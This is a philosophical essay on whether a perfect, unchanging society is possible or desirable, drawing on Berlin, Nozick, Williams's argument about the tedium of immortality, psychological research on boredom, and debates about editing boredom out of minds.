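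An earlier version of the idea was the "long reflection", which MacAskill promoted with the philosopher Toby Ord. In a long reflection, humanity first makes itself safe from calamity and then debates the nature of the good life until it has worked out what the most flourishing society would be. MacAskill now treats this as only one form a viatopia might take.

Popper would have had reasons to be uneasy about MacAskill's viatopia. People who are ill or hungry today have a claim to help before a debate ends. MacAskill also wants a viatopia's structures to be hard to overturn, so he would fix the procedure while leaving the result open. But people can disagree about procedures as bitterly as about ideals. Someone has to decide which arguments count as better, and a believer who takes scripture as the final authority will answer differently from a utilitarian.

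MacAskill has the stronger case where a decision can't be undone, because a society that dealt only with its worst current problem might end up in a permanent arrangement it hadn't chosen. For most ordinary suffering, Popper's rule seems good enough, and a society in viatopia could still follow it.

### Berlin's three assumptions

In *The Decline of Utopian Ideas in the West*, Berlin traced the belief in a perfect society to three assumptions: that every genuine question has one true answer, that there is some way of finding it, and that all the true answers fit together like the pieces of a jigsaw puzzle, because one truth can't contradict another. Anyone who applies these assumptions to questions about how to live will expect the answers to add up to a description of the perfect life. Berlin thought most utopias are therefore static, because nobody living in one would have anything left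 to wish for.

While someone who argues from error doubts that people can find the answers, Berlin objects that the answers don't fit together. In *The Pursuit of the Ideal*, he gives the example of strict justice, which some people hold as an absolute value but which is incompatible with mercy in particular cases. One person thinks she should always tell the truth, while another thinks the truth is sometimes too painful to tell. Total liberty for wolves, he writes, "is death to the lambs". When such values conflict, that doesn't mean one of them is false. He calls the idea of a perfect whole in which all good things coexist "conceptually incoherent", and says that people are "doomed to choose".

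Most conflicts between good things come from circumstances that could change. A town that can't afford both a hospital and a school could have both if it had more money. But a judge who has to choose between imposing the full penalty and waiving it would face the same choice even if she were richer or wiser. If a perfect society has to contain both full justice and full mercy towards the same person, it is as impossible as a triangle with four corners, so people can't get closer to it.

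Some of Berlin's examples are weaker than others. The wolves threaten the lambs only as long as they want to eat them, so a change in the wolves, or a good fence, would let both have their liberty. He also says that society may have to curtail liberty in order to feed the hungry, but that conflict would end if nobody was hungry. Justice and mercy survive abundance better, although a world in which nobody did wrong would never have to choose between them. (Berlin could answer that such a world would then have no mercy in it, and that this is a loss too.)

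If he is right that some conflicts would remain in any world, no society can contain every good thing in full. But a static optimum only has to be as good as possible. If liberty is worth twice as much as equality, some mixture of the two is best, and a society could find that mixture and keep it.

To rule this out, Berlin must also claim that such values have no common measure, so that nobody can say how much of one makes up for the loss of another. Then there may be many possible societies, none better than the rest, each lacking something that another has. There would be no single best society, but that would not give people in any of these societies a reason to leave. They could regret what they had missed and still stay, because none of the others would be better.

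Berlin has another argument that does favour change. Children who get the freedom and comfort their grandparents longed for soon forget the old troubles, he says, and face new problems that the solutions created. If they solve those, they will face others, and nobody can predict which. This observation about history and human nature doesn't depend on values being incompatible. It might stop being true of people who understood themselves much better.

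### Taking turns or living side by side

If two goods exclude each other, people can have them at different times, or different people can have them at the same time. Suppose that a monastery scores 10 for contemplation and 2 for adventure, a port scores the reverse, and a town that attempts both scores 4 for each. A world of such towns averages 4 for each good. A world that is all monasteries for one century and all ports for the next averages 6 for each. A world that is always half monasteries and half ports also averages 6 for each, without ever having to change.

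Even taking turns would not amount to open-ended change, because a world that alternated forever between monastery and port would keep repeating the same cycle. Conflict among goods leads to endless novelty only if there is an endless supply of different goods.

Some goods do need a whole world. One planet can't be both untouched wilderness and fully settled, and if everyone shares one faith, nobody is practising another. With only one planet, people could have these goods only at different times. Berlin was also impressed by the eighteenth-century philosopher Giambattista Vico, who thought that only a violent and ambitious society could have produced Homer's poems, and that later ages could not have written them. That may explain why some of the goods found in history could not have been combined in a single period. But it doesn't show that a Homeric society and a philosophical one couldn't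 exist at the same time on different continents, if enough people wanted to live in the violent one.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, one of Robert Nozick's arguments for many communities starts from Berlin's premise that people can't realise all goods at once. They must trade some for others, and there is little reason to think that everyone will want to make the same trade. So each community should offer a different mixture, and each person can choose the one closest to what she prefers. He also argues from how different people are. He lists several dozen, including Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Picasso, Moses and the reader's parents, and asks what single society would be best for all of them. Both arguments support variety at one time, which a set of unchanging communities could provide.

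A further argument, about error, introduces change. Nozick supposes that one kind of society really is best for everyone and considers two ways to find it. With a "design device", people sit down and work out what the best society is. He asks the reader to imagine cavemen doing this for all time, and then to say why the reasons for smiling at them don't apply to us. A "filter device" instead generates many candidates and eliminates the bad ones. In his framework, people try out different communities and leave or modify the ones they find defective. Some communities fail, others split, and others attract members and imitators. As the surviving communities get better, the ideas for new ones should get better too. Because people keep records, they can also retry something that failed earlier, whereas biological evolution can't easily recover a lost mutation.

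So Nozick's utopia has many communities because goods conflict, and they keep changing because of ignorance. The filter could eventually leave only one pattern, if everyone freely chose to live in the same way. Nozick thinks the framework would be the best means of making such a society stable, but he doesn't believe people are alike enough to all choose the same life.

He admits that the filter works less well in reality than in theory. Moving is expensive, people don't know what other communities are like, and some communities may keep their members ignorant to stop them leaving. A deeper weakness is that the filter removes only what residents dislike. If every community treated animals cruelly, no one would move away because of it, and the animals couldn't leave. Correcting an error that everybody shares requires something more like MacAskill's reflection, in which someone might be persuaded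 that a practice is wrong even though it suits her.

Nozick also notices that change can wrong people. Someone may have spent most of her life in a community, with friends and work there, when it begins to turn into a place she dislikes. Telling her "If you don't like it here, leave" is much harsher than telling her "don't join" would have been at the start. He suggests that people who join a community could have it agree in advance to compensate them if it departs from a specified structure, which would still allow it to change.

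Berlin's view also challenges the long reflection and the calculation about settling too early, because both assume that there is a right ideal to find. If Berlin is correct, people might debate in safety for ten thousand years and end with several ideals that nobody could refute or combine. They would still have learned a great deal, since a long debate could expose the many ideals that are bad. But once they knew that the remaining disagreements had no answer, they would gain nothing by waiting longer. They would have no reason to impose one ideal on everyone, and each community could settle into its own and stay there.

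## Whether an endless good life must become boring

In "The Makropulos Case" (1973), the British philosopher Bernard Williams argued that anyone who lived long enough would grow tired of even a good way of life, and that we are lucky to be able to die. He was writing about one person who lives for ever, and his argument is much weaker when applied to a society that stays the same for ever.

### Elina Makropulos

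Williams took his example from a play by Karel Čapek. Elina Makropulos is a celebrated singer whose father, physician to a sixteenth-century emperor, tried out an elixir of life on her. She is now 342, and nothing gives her any joy. "In the end it is the same," she says, "singing and silence." She refuses another dose and dies, and a young woman destroys the formula while some older men protest. (Williams writes that she had been 42 for three hundred years. He was 42 himself when he gave the lecture, and Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin (2014), in *Immortality and Boredom*, correct her ages to 37 and 337.)

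Elina's body has not aged, so Williams looks for the problem in her desires. Many desires depend on expecting to be alive. People want breakfast tomorrow because they expect to be here, but wanting breakfast rarely gives them a reason to stay alive. A *categorical desire* doesn't depend on that expectation, so it can give a person a reason to go on living. Someone who considers suicide and decides against it because she wants to see her daughter grow up has a categorical desire. Most people have many and can lose one without despair. Elina has lost all of hers, because "everything that could happen and make sense to" a woman of her character has already happened.

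Pereira and Timmerman (2020), in *The (un)desirability of immortality*, set out Williams's argument in numbered premises, which come to roughly this:

- Every categorical desire runs out in time, because the person either satisfies it or loses interest.
- So anyone who lives long enough will either have no categorical desires left or have new ones.
- If she has none left, she will be unbearably bored and have no reason to live.
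- If she has new ones that are very different from her old ones, her later life is not one that she has any reason to want now.

The claim about new desires is less obvious than the one about boredom. Pereira and Timmerman support it with a case from the philosopher Jeff McMahan. A twenty-year-old will die within five years unless she takes a treatment that would give her about sixty more happy years. The treatment would also make her hate the sports she likes, lose touch with her closest friends and spend her life on projects that would seem bizarre to her today. Pereira and Timmerman expect most people to hesitate or refuse. If that hesitation is justified, a future has to be one that the person can care about now, however long and happy it would be.

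Williams still seems to have left out the way most people live, keeping roughly the same character for decades and taking up new interests as old ones fade. Gorman, in *Williams and the Desirability of Body-Bound Immortality Revisited*, repairs the argument by denying that a person can become interested in just anything. People have a limited stock of possible interests, which depends on who they are and what they have already done, and they can't add to it by deciding to. Someone who takes up Japanese only to keep boredom away cares about it the way a passenger to London cares about finding her seat on the plane, only as a means to something else.

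This is a better argument than the one Williams's critics usually attack, but it has a gap. Even if a person only ever has five new interests within reach, she could go on for ever if each one she took up brought others into reach, as learning the piano might lead to tuning, and tuning to the physics of strings. To prove that she must run out, Williams would have to show that all these paths together are finite. Gorman presents the claim that they are as Williams's belief about human psychology, and doesn't prove it.

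### Pleasures that last

The philosopher John Martin Fischer, who has argued against Williams since 1994, denies that every categorical desire runs out. He calls some pleasures "self-exhausting", because someone who has climbed Everest or solved a proof may have no wish to do it again. Others, such as a favourite song or fireworks at New Year, are "repeatable" and stay fresh if spaced out. MacLean (2024), in *Longevity*, agrees, and thinks a person could keep rereading *Pride and Prejudice* with long enough gaps between readings. He remembers his wife's uncle Wally, who met the same friends at a diner every morning for decades and always looked forward to it.

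Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin quote the philosopher Corliss Lamont, who had been drinking water for sixty-two years and still loved it. This shows that a pleasure can last, but thirst is a standard example of a desire that people have only because they are alive. Fischer's better example is a comfortable life with some good meals and music every week and great sex once a month, forever. He grants that this life leaves out much of what people value, such as love and helping others, but he finds it implausible that someone living it would have no reason to prefer it to death. It is hard to disagree as long as the pleasures last.

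Gorman doubts that pleasure would be enough to prevent boredom, because people get bored when nothing interests them, even if they still have pleasures. Someone who has watched her favourite film hundreds of times still thinks it's good, but she has run out of things to notice in it. Ordinary boredom passes, whereas Williams's argument requires a permanent boredom with everything, caused by the person correctly seeing that nothing is left that could hold her interest. Shelly Kagan describes someone who has looked at billions of great works of art. He says the works she hasn't seen are "not new in a way that can still engage you afresh".

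Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin reply that Kagan seems to treat a painting as information that the viewer takes away and then has no more use for. They say it would be bizarre for someone who had had many friends to announce that she had got all she could from friendship. They also think Williams and his supporters are wrong to imagine a person's possible projects as a large but finite library, because people keep writing novels and new diseases keep appearing for researchers to cure. Gorman thinks the library is a good comparison, because each person's library holds only the books she is able to care about.

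Even so, Gorman thinks that some desires could last forever, such as the desire to paint one's best painting yet, or to do one good deed a day. I doubt the painter's desire could. If her ability has a limit, her improvements must eventually become too small for anyone to see. Gorman makes a similar objection about a musician who keeps inventing instruments to master, since learning a trumpet with a slightly longer bell would soon stop being interesting. The desire to do good deeds is a more convincing example, because other people keep having new troubles.

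Whether someone would get bored may depend on temperament. Gorman mentions that the philosopher Larry Temkin would find such a life tedious, but that Derek Parfit had told Temkin he never tired of *The Marriage of Figaro*. In *Immortality without boredom*, Bortolotti and Nagasawa (2009) argue that even someone whose categorical desires never change need not become permanently bored. They distinguish situational boredom, which comes from what a person is doing at the time, from habitual boredom, which is a lasting condition. The four-hundredth performance of an opera may bore someone, but that boredom ends when she does something else. Williams has to show that repetition would produce habitual boredom. He could answer that someone who had used up every interest would have nothing else to do, but his argument would then depend on whether interests run out.

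Thaddeus Metz, whose reply Pereira and Timmerman also discuss, argues that a bored person can still have a reason to live. Even if Mother Teresa had been bored by every moment of her work, her life would have had meaning because she helped many people. But if she carried on because she wanted those people to have help, she had a categorical desire and so was not in Elina's position.

### Forgetting and starting again

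In *Against the Tedium of Immortality*, Bruckner (2012) accepts that people satisfy their desires but denies that those desires are then gone for good. People forget, so they can enjoy old things again. Even when they remember, a desire often comes back after a long enough rest, and an endless life always has time for that. He also expects people to keep inventing new pastimes, careers and ways of life.

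Forgetting could keep a modest supply of experiences from becoming boring. Someone who reads two novels a week and forgets each one within fifty years could reread the same 5,200 novels for ever, and each would seem new to her.

Roy Perrett finds this sort of life "nauseating". Pereira and Timmerman report his view that someone who keeps forgetting her progress can never really advance, because she has either never reached her goal or already reached it infinitely many times. Gorman adds that the most interesting parts of life may be the ones people are least likely to forget. An intelligent immortal would also work out that she had probably done all this before, which might put her off.

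Repeating activities would put some people off and not others. A woman who realises she is learning the piano for the tenth time in ten thousand years may feel cheated, or she may simply enjoy playing. Perrett's objection applies best to projects with an end goal, such as finding a proof. It applies less well to reading a novel, because people don't read novels in order to be done with them.

### Becoming someone else

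Sophie-Grace Chappell argues that a person can have reason to want a future in which her desires are quite different. In McMahan's case the change is sudden, but in a long life people replace their projects a few at a time. The projects overlap "like the threads in a rope", she writes, and no single project has to last the whole life. On this view, a person of thirty can care about what happens to her at a thousand, because each change along the way makes sense. Williams conceded something close to this in a later essay, *Persons, Character and Morality*. He wrote that a man might "recapture an interest" in a distant future if he could see the series of changes that led to it.

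Marya Schechtman objects that a person can lose her identity slowly as well as quickly. Pereira and Timmerman suggest imagining gradually turning into a political extremist or becoming obsessed with golf. Turning into an extremist is a good reason to dread a particular future, but it would be just as bad at sixty as at six hundred, so the example doesn't count against long lives in particular.

Another objection to Williams, from David Benatar, is that very young children don't have the desires they will have as adults, so Williams's argument seems to imply that they have no reason to grow up. Pereira and Timmerman write that one of them wanted as a child to be a professional footballer, and would have found it alienating to learn that he would become a philosopher. He still had good reason to go on living. If he could change that much between eight and thirty-eight and still have a reason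 to live, it is hard to see why a similar change over the next three hundred years would take that reason away.

Chappell also asks what counts as repetition. Someone who climbs the same mountain twice in different weather has repeated herself if the activity is described as climbing that mountain, but not if the description includes the weather. Gorman answers that an activity is repetitive, in the relevant sense, when it offers a person nothing she hasn't already made use of. This definition is reasonable, but nobody can say in advance how soon a given person's activities would meet it. In *Immortality and Meaning*, Burley (2009) examines the dispute between Chappell and Williams and concludes that neither side has firm grounds for its claims.

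### How risky a long life would be

Thomas Nagel observed that, given the choice between dying now and living another week, he would always choose the week, and so he would be glad to live for ever. Fischer uses this against Williams in The Philosophers' Magazine, and New Statesman's *Is the quest for immortality worse than death* (2019) repeats Nagel's suggestion that Williams may just have been more easily bored than Nagel. But Nagel could only report how he felt at the time. Elina would presumably have chosen another week for most of her three hundred years, yet she eventually refused to prolong her life.

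Gorman concludes that some people might enjoy living for ever, but that nobody has good reason to think they would, since the only way to find out is to live far longer than anyone has. If the elixir could bring either infinite good or infinite tedium, the usual method of weighing outcomes by their probabilities gives no answer, and Gorman advises caution. Pereira and Timmerman reply that refusing the elixir is risky too, because one might miss an infinite good. They also mention Michael Cholbi's suggestion that if good things wear out, bad things should as well, so even endless tedium might eventually become less bad.

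The risk of endless boredom is much smaller if people can change their minds. New Statesman asks whether its readers would take an elixir that rules out both reversal and suicide. Outside religious ideas of heaven, there is little reason to expect such terms. Elina, for example, could refuse her next dose. In the interview *We Should Want Immortality* (2024), Fischer says he prefers a greatly extended life to true immortality because it leaves a way out. Someone who left after ten bored years would have had a long good life with ten bad years at the end. That is worse than leaving before the boredom began, but it is hardly a reason to refuse the extra centuries.

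Even people who never aged would eventually die. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin cite an estimate by the longevity researcher Steven Austad that they would live 5,775 years on average before an accident killed them. If the risk stayed the same every year, about 18% of them would reach ten thousand years, and about one in 33 million would reach a hundred thousand. The question for such a life is therefore whether a person's interests would last several thousand years. Samuel Scheffler thinks Williams's argument was never really about immortality, according to an essay from IEET, a technology-ethics institute. Elina was not immortal, and somebody with few interests might run out of them by ninety.

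### From one life to a whole society

An unchanging society is still new to each person born into it, so Williams's argument hardly touches one whose members are born and die. (People who had altered their minds so that they couldn't be bored would escape the argument too.)

MacLean's *Longevity* (2005) compares two worlds with the same constant population. In one, everybody lives in good health to eighty, and in the other to a hundred. MacLean prefers the world with shorter lives because it has more room for newcomers. The table shows how much room each lifespan leaves for newcomers in a population of eight million, and adds two longer lifespans.

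| Length of each life | Births a year | People born in 500 years |
|---|---|---|
| 80 years | 100,000 | 50 million |
| 100 years | 80,000 | 40 million |
| 1,000 years | 8,000 | 4 million |
| Endless | 0 | 0 |

If everyone first reads a certain novel at twenty, the middle column also gives the number of people who discover it each year. A society where people live eighty years could keep the same books for ever and still have 100,000 new readers annually. As lives get longer, fewer people each year encounter the society's culture for the first time, and when nobody dies and nobody is born, there are no new readers.

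Williams's argument is strongest for a fixed group of immortals in an unchanging society, because some of the replies to him depend on the world producing new things. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin rely partly on new novels and new diseases, and Bruckner partly on new ways of life. Immortals in an unchanging society would have to rely on repeatable pleasures, forgetting, desires that come back, and one another's daily troubles. That might be enough to keep some of them from getting bored.

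Change can also take away what makes a long life worth living. Mitchell-Yellin, in *Reflections on Meaning and Immortality*, argues that philosophers should look at what people value instead of what they desire. On this view, changes in what the world offers threaten an immortal's life more than repetition does. Someone who loves singing in a cathedral choir might enjoy it for a thousand years and then find that there are no choirs left. An unchanging society would protect her from that.

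MacLean thinks the real problem with immortality is that it would undermine some of our values. People build cathedrals and protect the environment partly for those who come after them, and if nobody new were ever born, there would be no one to leave anything to. An unchanging society with births and deaths would preserve some of that purpose, because each generation could hand on the cathedral in good repair, but nobody could leave behind a kind of building the city had never had.

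MacLean also says that new people improve a culture's music and food, and that younger academics bring fresher ideas. An unchanging society could not benefit from newcomers in this way, because improving the music would change the society. The newcomers would still enjoy discovering the old music, and might remind their elders why it was good.

Some people in such a society might still be dissatisfied. A young composer who knew five centuries of work in the same style could be tired of it before she wrote anything herself. If she most wanted to write something unlike any earlier music, she would be frustrated there however short her life was. Most of her neighbours, who only wanted to play the old pieces well, could practise them for eighty years and still have plenty to learn.

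## Whether boredom should be designed out of minds

If people learn to edit their own minds, some may want to remove boredom. The young composer could then keep enjoying the old music for as long as she lived. Whether this would be an improvement depends partly on what boredom does for people.

### What boredom does

In *Just think: The challenges of the disengaged mind* (2014), Timothy Wilson and colleagues asked students to sit alone in a bare room for six to fifteen minutes, without phones or pens, and entertain themselves with their thoughts. On average, the students rated their enjoyment near the middle of a nine-point scale. In another of the eleven studies, people who had only their thoughts rated their enjoyment at 3.2, while people who could read, listen to music or browse the web rated theirs at 6.9.

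In the best-known study, students first felt an electric shock, and most said they would pay to avoid another. Each student then spent fifteen minutes alone with a button that delivered the same shock. Of the 42 who had said they would pay, 12 of the 18 men and 6 of the 24 women pressed the button at least once, and one man pressed it 190 times.

Wilson and colleagues concluded that many people found being alone with their thoughts worse than an electric shock. Fox and colleagues objected in *Is thinking really aversive?* (2014) that 57% of the students never shocked themselves and only 17% did so more than twice, so nearly everyone spent nearly all the time thinking. In *Would you fund this movie?* (2014), Wilson, Gilbert and colleagues replied that they had expected people to enjoy thinking and were surprised by the results.

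In *Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure*, Eder, Maas and colleagues (2022) conclude from later experiments that many people shocked themselves simply out of curiosity. The researchers gave participants four buttons, for a familiar shock, a weaker one, a stronger one and a random one. Someone who only wanted a distraction would presumably press the weakest. In the first experiment, 62 of 70 people shocked themselves, and most of them tried every kind. They also rated the waiting time as slightly pleasant. In another experiment, people shocked themselves even when they had help thinking pleasant thoughts. The people who pressed most often also tended to report more boredom, so boredom may have played a part too.

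These experiments show how much people in an empty room want something to happen, but not that thinking is painful. *Boredom and curiosity*, a 2024 review, compares boredom to hunger, which almost any food will satisfy, and curiosity to an appetite for a particular food. *Experienced entropy drives choice behavior in a boring decision-making task* (2022) found the same tendency without shocks. People choosing repeatedly between two options came to avoid the one with more monotonous stimulation, and this bias correlated with how bored they said they were.

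Agrawal, Mattar and colleagues (2021), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Opportunity Costs*, explain boredom as a signal of missed opportunities. In their account, a task is worth the reward it brings now plus the value of whatever a person can learn from it to make better choices later. Once she has mastered the task, its learning value falls to zero, even if the reward stays the same. She would then do better to look elsewhere, and boredom prompts her to do so.

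They support this with experiments by Geana and colleagues, who had people guess the next number in a series. In one version the numbers clustered around a learnable average, in another they were random, and in a third the experimenters announced each number before the guess. The third version paid best because nobody could get it wrong. But when people could switch freely between versions, they spent the most time on the first, where there was something to learn.

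Agrawal and colleagues also explain why boredom grows when the task itself hasn't changed. Suppose one option always gives a reward of 1, while another starts at 0 and moves up or down by 1 each round, with equal chances. The second option's average stays at 0, below the steady option's reward. But after four rounds there is a 31% chance that it gives more than 1, and after a hundred rounds the chance is 46%, with an 18% chance that it gives 10 or more. Checking it once gives up about 1 on average, but someone who finds a higher reward can stay and collect it. The longer someone has kept to the steady option, the more they stand to gain by checking the other.

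### Dissatisfied learners

Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, tested whether a tendency to be dissatisfied could help a simple computer program learn. The program moved around a seven-by-seven maze and scored a point for each step it spent at the food. It learned by trial and error from a separate reward that the researchers designed. In some versions they subtracted from this reward what the program had come to expect, which imitates habituation. In others they subtracted a fixed level of aspiration, which imitates comparing what you have with what you want. The table gives average scores over 2,500 steps when the food stayed in one place, and over 5,000 steps when it moved every 1,250 steps.

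| What the program learned from | Food stays | Food moves |
|---|---|---|
| Food alone | 1,322 | 840 |
| Food, with habituation | 1,447 | 1,483 |
| Food, with comparison | 2,097 | 2,669 |
| Food, with both | 2,067 | 2,846 |

Most of the benefit came from comparison. A program that learned from food alone had nothing to steer it toward new squares rather than empty ones it had already visited. With comparison, every empty square registered as worse than expected, so the program moved on to squares it hadn't tried. When the food moved, comparison and habituation also helped it leave the old location sooner.

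Dissatisfaction also had drawbacks. In a larger maze, comparison alone could make the program avoid the food, because each visit sent it back to a starting point that it had learned to rate very badly. Adding habituation corrected this. When the program chose among ten almost equally good options, comparison only lowered the reward it received. When rewards drifted constantly, the most successful program raised its aspirations at every step and became less and less satisfied.

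Dubey and colleagues did not model boredom, which they leave for future work, and nobody should read a program's reward as a feeling. But their results fit Agrawal and colleagues' explanation. In both cases, dissatisfaction with the present helps a learner find something better, if something better exists.

### When nothing is left to learn

In a static optimum there would be nothing better to find, so a drive to look for improvements would make people less satisfied and no more successful, as aspirations did for the program with ten nearly equal options. Boredom can already be useless in this way. When Geana and colleagues told some people that an interesting task was coming later, those people found their current task more boring, even though they couldn't switch.

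People in a finished society could still have a use for boredom, because each child would start out ignorant, and a child who could sit happily in front of a wall might never learn to read. A designer who wanted to keep this benefit could let boredom fade with age. Dubey and colleagues mention a similar possibility, in which some higher control keeps a learner happy once the learner performs well enough.

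Boredom also counterbalances people's dislike of effort. Embrey, Mason and Newell (2024) note in *Too hard, too easy, or just right?* that people usually dislike mental effort and will sometimes give up money or time to avoid it. If a designer removed boredom but not this dislike, people might stop doing much of anything.

The argument from error applies here too. If people wrongly believed that they had found the best way to live, and then made themselves unable to tire of it, they would lose one of the things that might have alerted them to the mistake. They could still search for better ways to live, however. In *In Praise of Boredom* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, describes a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. It puts a lot of thought into finding better methods at first, then less as it finds fewer of them, and it never needs to feel bored.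 A society without boredom could likewise pay a few people to keep looking for improvements, but it would have to remember to do so, because nobody would feel that anything was missing.

### Pearce's gradients of bliss

The British philosopher David Pearce has argued since *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995) that people should use biotechnology to abolish suffering. One objection is that creatures in constant bliss would have no reason to do anything. Pearce replies that motivation needs only differences between better and worse feelings, which he calls gradients of bliss, and that even the worse feelings could be wonderful. A person whose feelings now range from −10 to 10 might one day range from 70 to 90. She would still prefer a new book to one she had just finished, but finishing a book would only take her from 85 to 75.

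Choices depend on comparisons, so adding the same amount to the value of every option doesn't change their ranking. Someone who values exploring at 8 and staying put at 5 will explore, and she will still explore if the values are 78 and 75. On this view, one could remove the unpleasantness of boredom but keep the loss of interest that makes people move on.

In the maze experiments, the program left empty squares because disappointment gave them a value below zero, while squares it had never tried had a value of zero. Dubey and colleagues point out that a program with an aspiration below zero would find empty squares rewarding and would probably never discover the food. This suggests that Pearce's people would face the same danger if every familiar thing felt marvellous and they expected nothing special from unfamiliar ones. Their expectations would have to rise along with their pleasures,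 so that the unknown still looked better than a known disappointment.

Pearce's proposal is therefore more modest than it sounds. Someone who enjoys a piece of music less after fifty hearings and looks for another keeps most of boredom's function, even if she feels wonderful throughout. It would be more drastic to make every hearing exactly as absorbing as the first.

Some people doubt that either change is needed. *Against Against Boredom* answers a proposal to edit boredom out of human lives. In the essay's discussion, one reader remarks that people can avoid pain without removing their capacity for it, if they live where nothing hurts them, and that they could avoid boredom by filling the world with interesting things. Filling the world this way would work only as long as the interesting things lasted.

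### Which repetitions ought to bore people

Yudkowsky would keep boredom, but only in some parts of life. He thinks people shouldn't get bored with breathing, because there are very few ways to do it, repetition is unavoidable, and everything else depends on it. Nor should they get bored with their most general aims and abilities, such as caring about others or changing their beliefs when the evidence changes. A scientist who got tired of following evidence and decided to believe whatever she read on an internet message board would not benefit from the change. People can keep these general aims and still do an enormous number of different things.

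Yudkowsky's middle level lies between the two and includes games, pieces of music and scientific problems. He thinks people should look for novelty there, and he roughly defines a new thing as one that people can still learn from. Playing the same level of a video game for ever would not count as novelty by this definition, even if the colours changed slightly each time.

Yudkowsky illustrates the danger of looking at the wrong level with a conscious chess program. It enjoys its games because every position is different, until it becomes able to watch its own workings and sees the same few steps repeating. The games are still as varied as before, and he argues that a mind could reasonably leave these repeated steps out of what it finds boring, as people do with breathing.

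He admits that he is describing how human boredom should work in the long run, not how it works now. He also denies that people value novelty only for what it leads to. Evolution may have given people boredom because exploring helped their ancestors, but they now want new things for their own sake, just as they enjoy sex while using birth control.

In a comment, the economist Robin Hanson asked whether this was a human idea of boredom or only Yudkowsky's. He wrote that many people are happy to keep winning the same way year after year, and want novelty mainly as a sign of status. Other readers proposed a simpler rule, that people don't get bored with anything that serves one of their goals. That rule seems too broad. Factory work serves the goal of earning a living, yet Agrawal and colleagues mention a survey in which many workers said they read novels or wrote letters on the job to relieve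 boredom.

Some pleasures also fall outside Yudkowsky's scheme. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom grants that a person might exhaust what is interesting in Shakespeare after a few decades, but he doesn't think the same is true of tea. In a passage reproduced in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, he suggests that a 200-year-old might value her 162,330th cup as much as one she drank at 100. She has nothing left to learn from tea by then and doesn't need it to live, but it would be odd to tell her she ought to be tired of it.

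That is a little over two cups a day, which leaves plenty of time for other things. The example shows that a good life can contain a lot of repetition, but not that a life of nothing but tea would be good.

### Whether a mind without boredom would repeat one moment for ever

In *Value is Fragile*, another essay from 2009, Yudkowsky argues that a future could lose almost all its worth if its makers left out just one human value. He imagines minds with nearly every human value except boredom, and expects them to replay one perfected experience forever.

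That conclusion does not follow from the absence of boredom alone. Suppose a mind has sixteen waking hours a day and values an hour of conversation at 10 and an hour of music at 8, however many hours it has already had. It will spend the whole day in conversation, which is worth 160, while an even split is worth 144. But suppose each extra hour of the same thing on the same day is worth less than the one before, so that c hours of conversation and m hours of music are worth 10√c + 8√m. The best day now has almost ten hours of conversation and just over six of music. It is worth about 51, compared with 40 for conversation alone.

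The second mind has only had enough for the day, which is different from being bored by repetition. If it wakes up wanting exactly the same conversation and music, it doesn't mind repetition and will repeat the day forever.

Other human values would make the repeated stretch even longer. A mind that wanted to see a child grow up would need years, and one that wanted a lifelong friend would need a lifetime, provided they wanted the real thing and not just the feeling of having had it. Such a mind might live the same good life over and over, roughly as people in an unchanging society do, except that there each life belongs to someone new. Repeating a whole life is much less obviously worthless than repeating a single moment, though Yudkowsky could still call it a terrible waste of the future.

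His worry was mainly about artificial minds that learn human values imperfectly. Katja Grace, who also writes about the risks of AI, replied that one could just as well call human faces fragile, since a face without a nose hardly looks like a face. But programs that learn to draw faces from examples don't usually leave out the nose. A program that learned values from human lives would probably pick up boredom too, because signs of it are everywhere. Nate Soares, another AI researcher, was unconvinced and asked whether the image that a face-drawing program rated most face-like would look human. He meant that a powerful machine would push its idea of a good future to the extreme, where small errors matter most.

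Grace's reply is about leaving out a value by accident, so it gives no reassurance to people who plan to remove boredom on purpose. But they have an advantage over the makers of Yudkowsky's minds because they could try the change on a few volunteers for ten years and see whether the volunteers still called their friends.

### Feeling bored and living a boring life

In Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994), a character called Peer exists as software and can rewrite his own desires. He spends a long time turning table legs on a lathe, completely absorbed because he has programmed himself to be. From time to time, his software replaces this passion with another. He never feels bored, but many readers will still think that a life spent making table legs is boring.

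Editing someone's mind can stop them feeling bored, but a boring life is one that contains little worth being interested in, and making someone interested in it doesn't obviously change what it contains. The reviewer at Astral Codex Ten thinks this is the real difficulty for Bostrom's utopians. They could easily make themselves feel fascinated and full of purpose, but those feelings might be mistaken. *Against Against Boredom* rests on a similar complaint, that removing boredom would improve people's feelings without improving their well-being.

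Pearce could deny that anything is missing. On his view, Peer's delight is as good as anyone's, and "boring" may be like "tasty", which means nothing without someone to taste. Yudkowsky takes a middle position. He imagines aliens who play the most exciting level of the most exciting game forever without tiring of it, and calls their civilisation boring by human standards. That gives humans a reason not to become like them, but it wouldn't show the aliens that they had made a mistake.

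What counts as boring also seems to depend on what a person is able to do. Bostrom jokes that his lectures will probably never interest his students as much as the toy xylophone they got when they turned one. A baby who plays with a xylophone all day doesn't have a boring life, but an adult who did nothing else would, even if someone had made her love it. Giving her the mind of a baby would solve this by making the life suit her perfectly, but hardly anyone would call the change an improvement.

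It is more promising to change a mind so that it notices more. Bostrom suggests that people who ran out of art could adjust what interests them and learn to notice ever finer differences. If Peer sharpened his eye enough to see something new in each piece of wood, he would have something real to be interested in. But he might still reach a point where each new table leg differed only trivially from the last.

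## Purpose when every problem has been solved

Nobody needs the table legs that Peer makes. In Bostrom's solved world, nearly everything people did would be just as unnecessary, because machines could do it better. But the worry that life would be empty without problems is much older than such machines.

### Mill, James and Orwell

From the age of fifteen, John Stuart Mill wanted to reform the world, and he based his happiness on that aim. He explains in his *Autobiography* that this seemed a safe choice because he could always make progress towards the aim but never fully achieve it. Then, in the autumn of 1826, he asked himself whether he would be happy if every reform he hoped for came about instantly. His answer was "No!", and he felt he had nothing left to live for.

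He began to recover some months later, when a passage in a memoir moved him to tears and he found he could still feel. But he continued to worry that if reformers succeeded and everyone was free and comfortable, pleasures might stop being pleasures, because no struggle or hardship would keep them fresh. In 1828 he read Wordsworth, whose poems gave him a joy that didn't depend on struggle and that better social conditions would increase.

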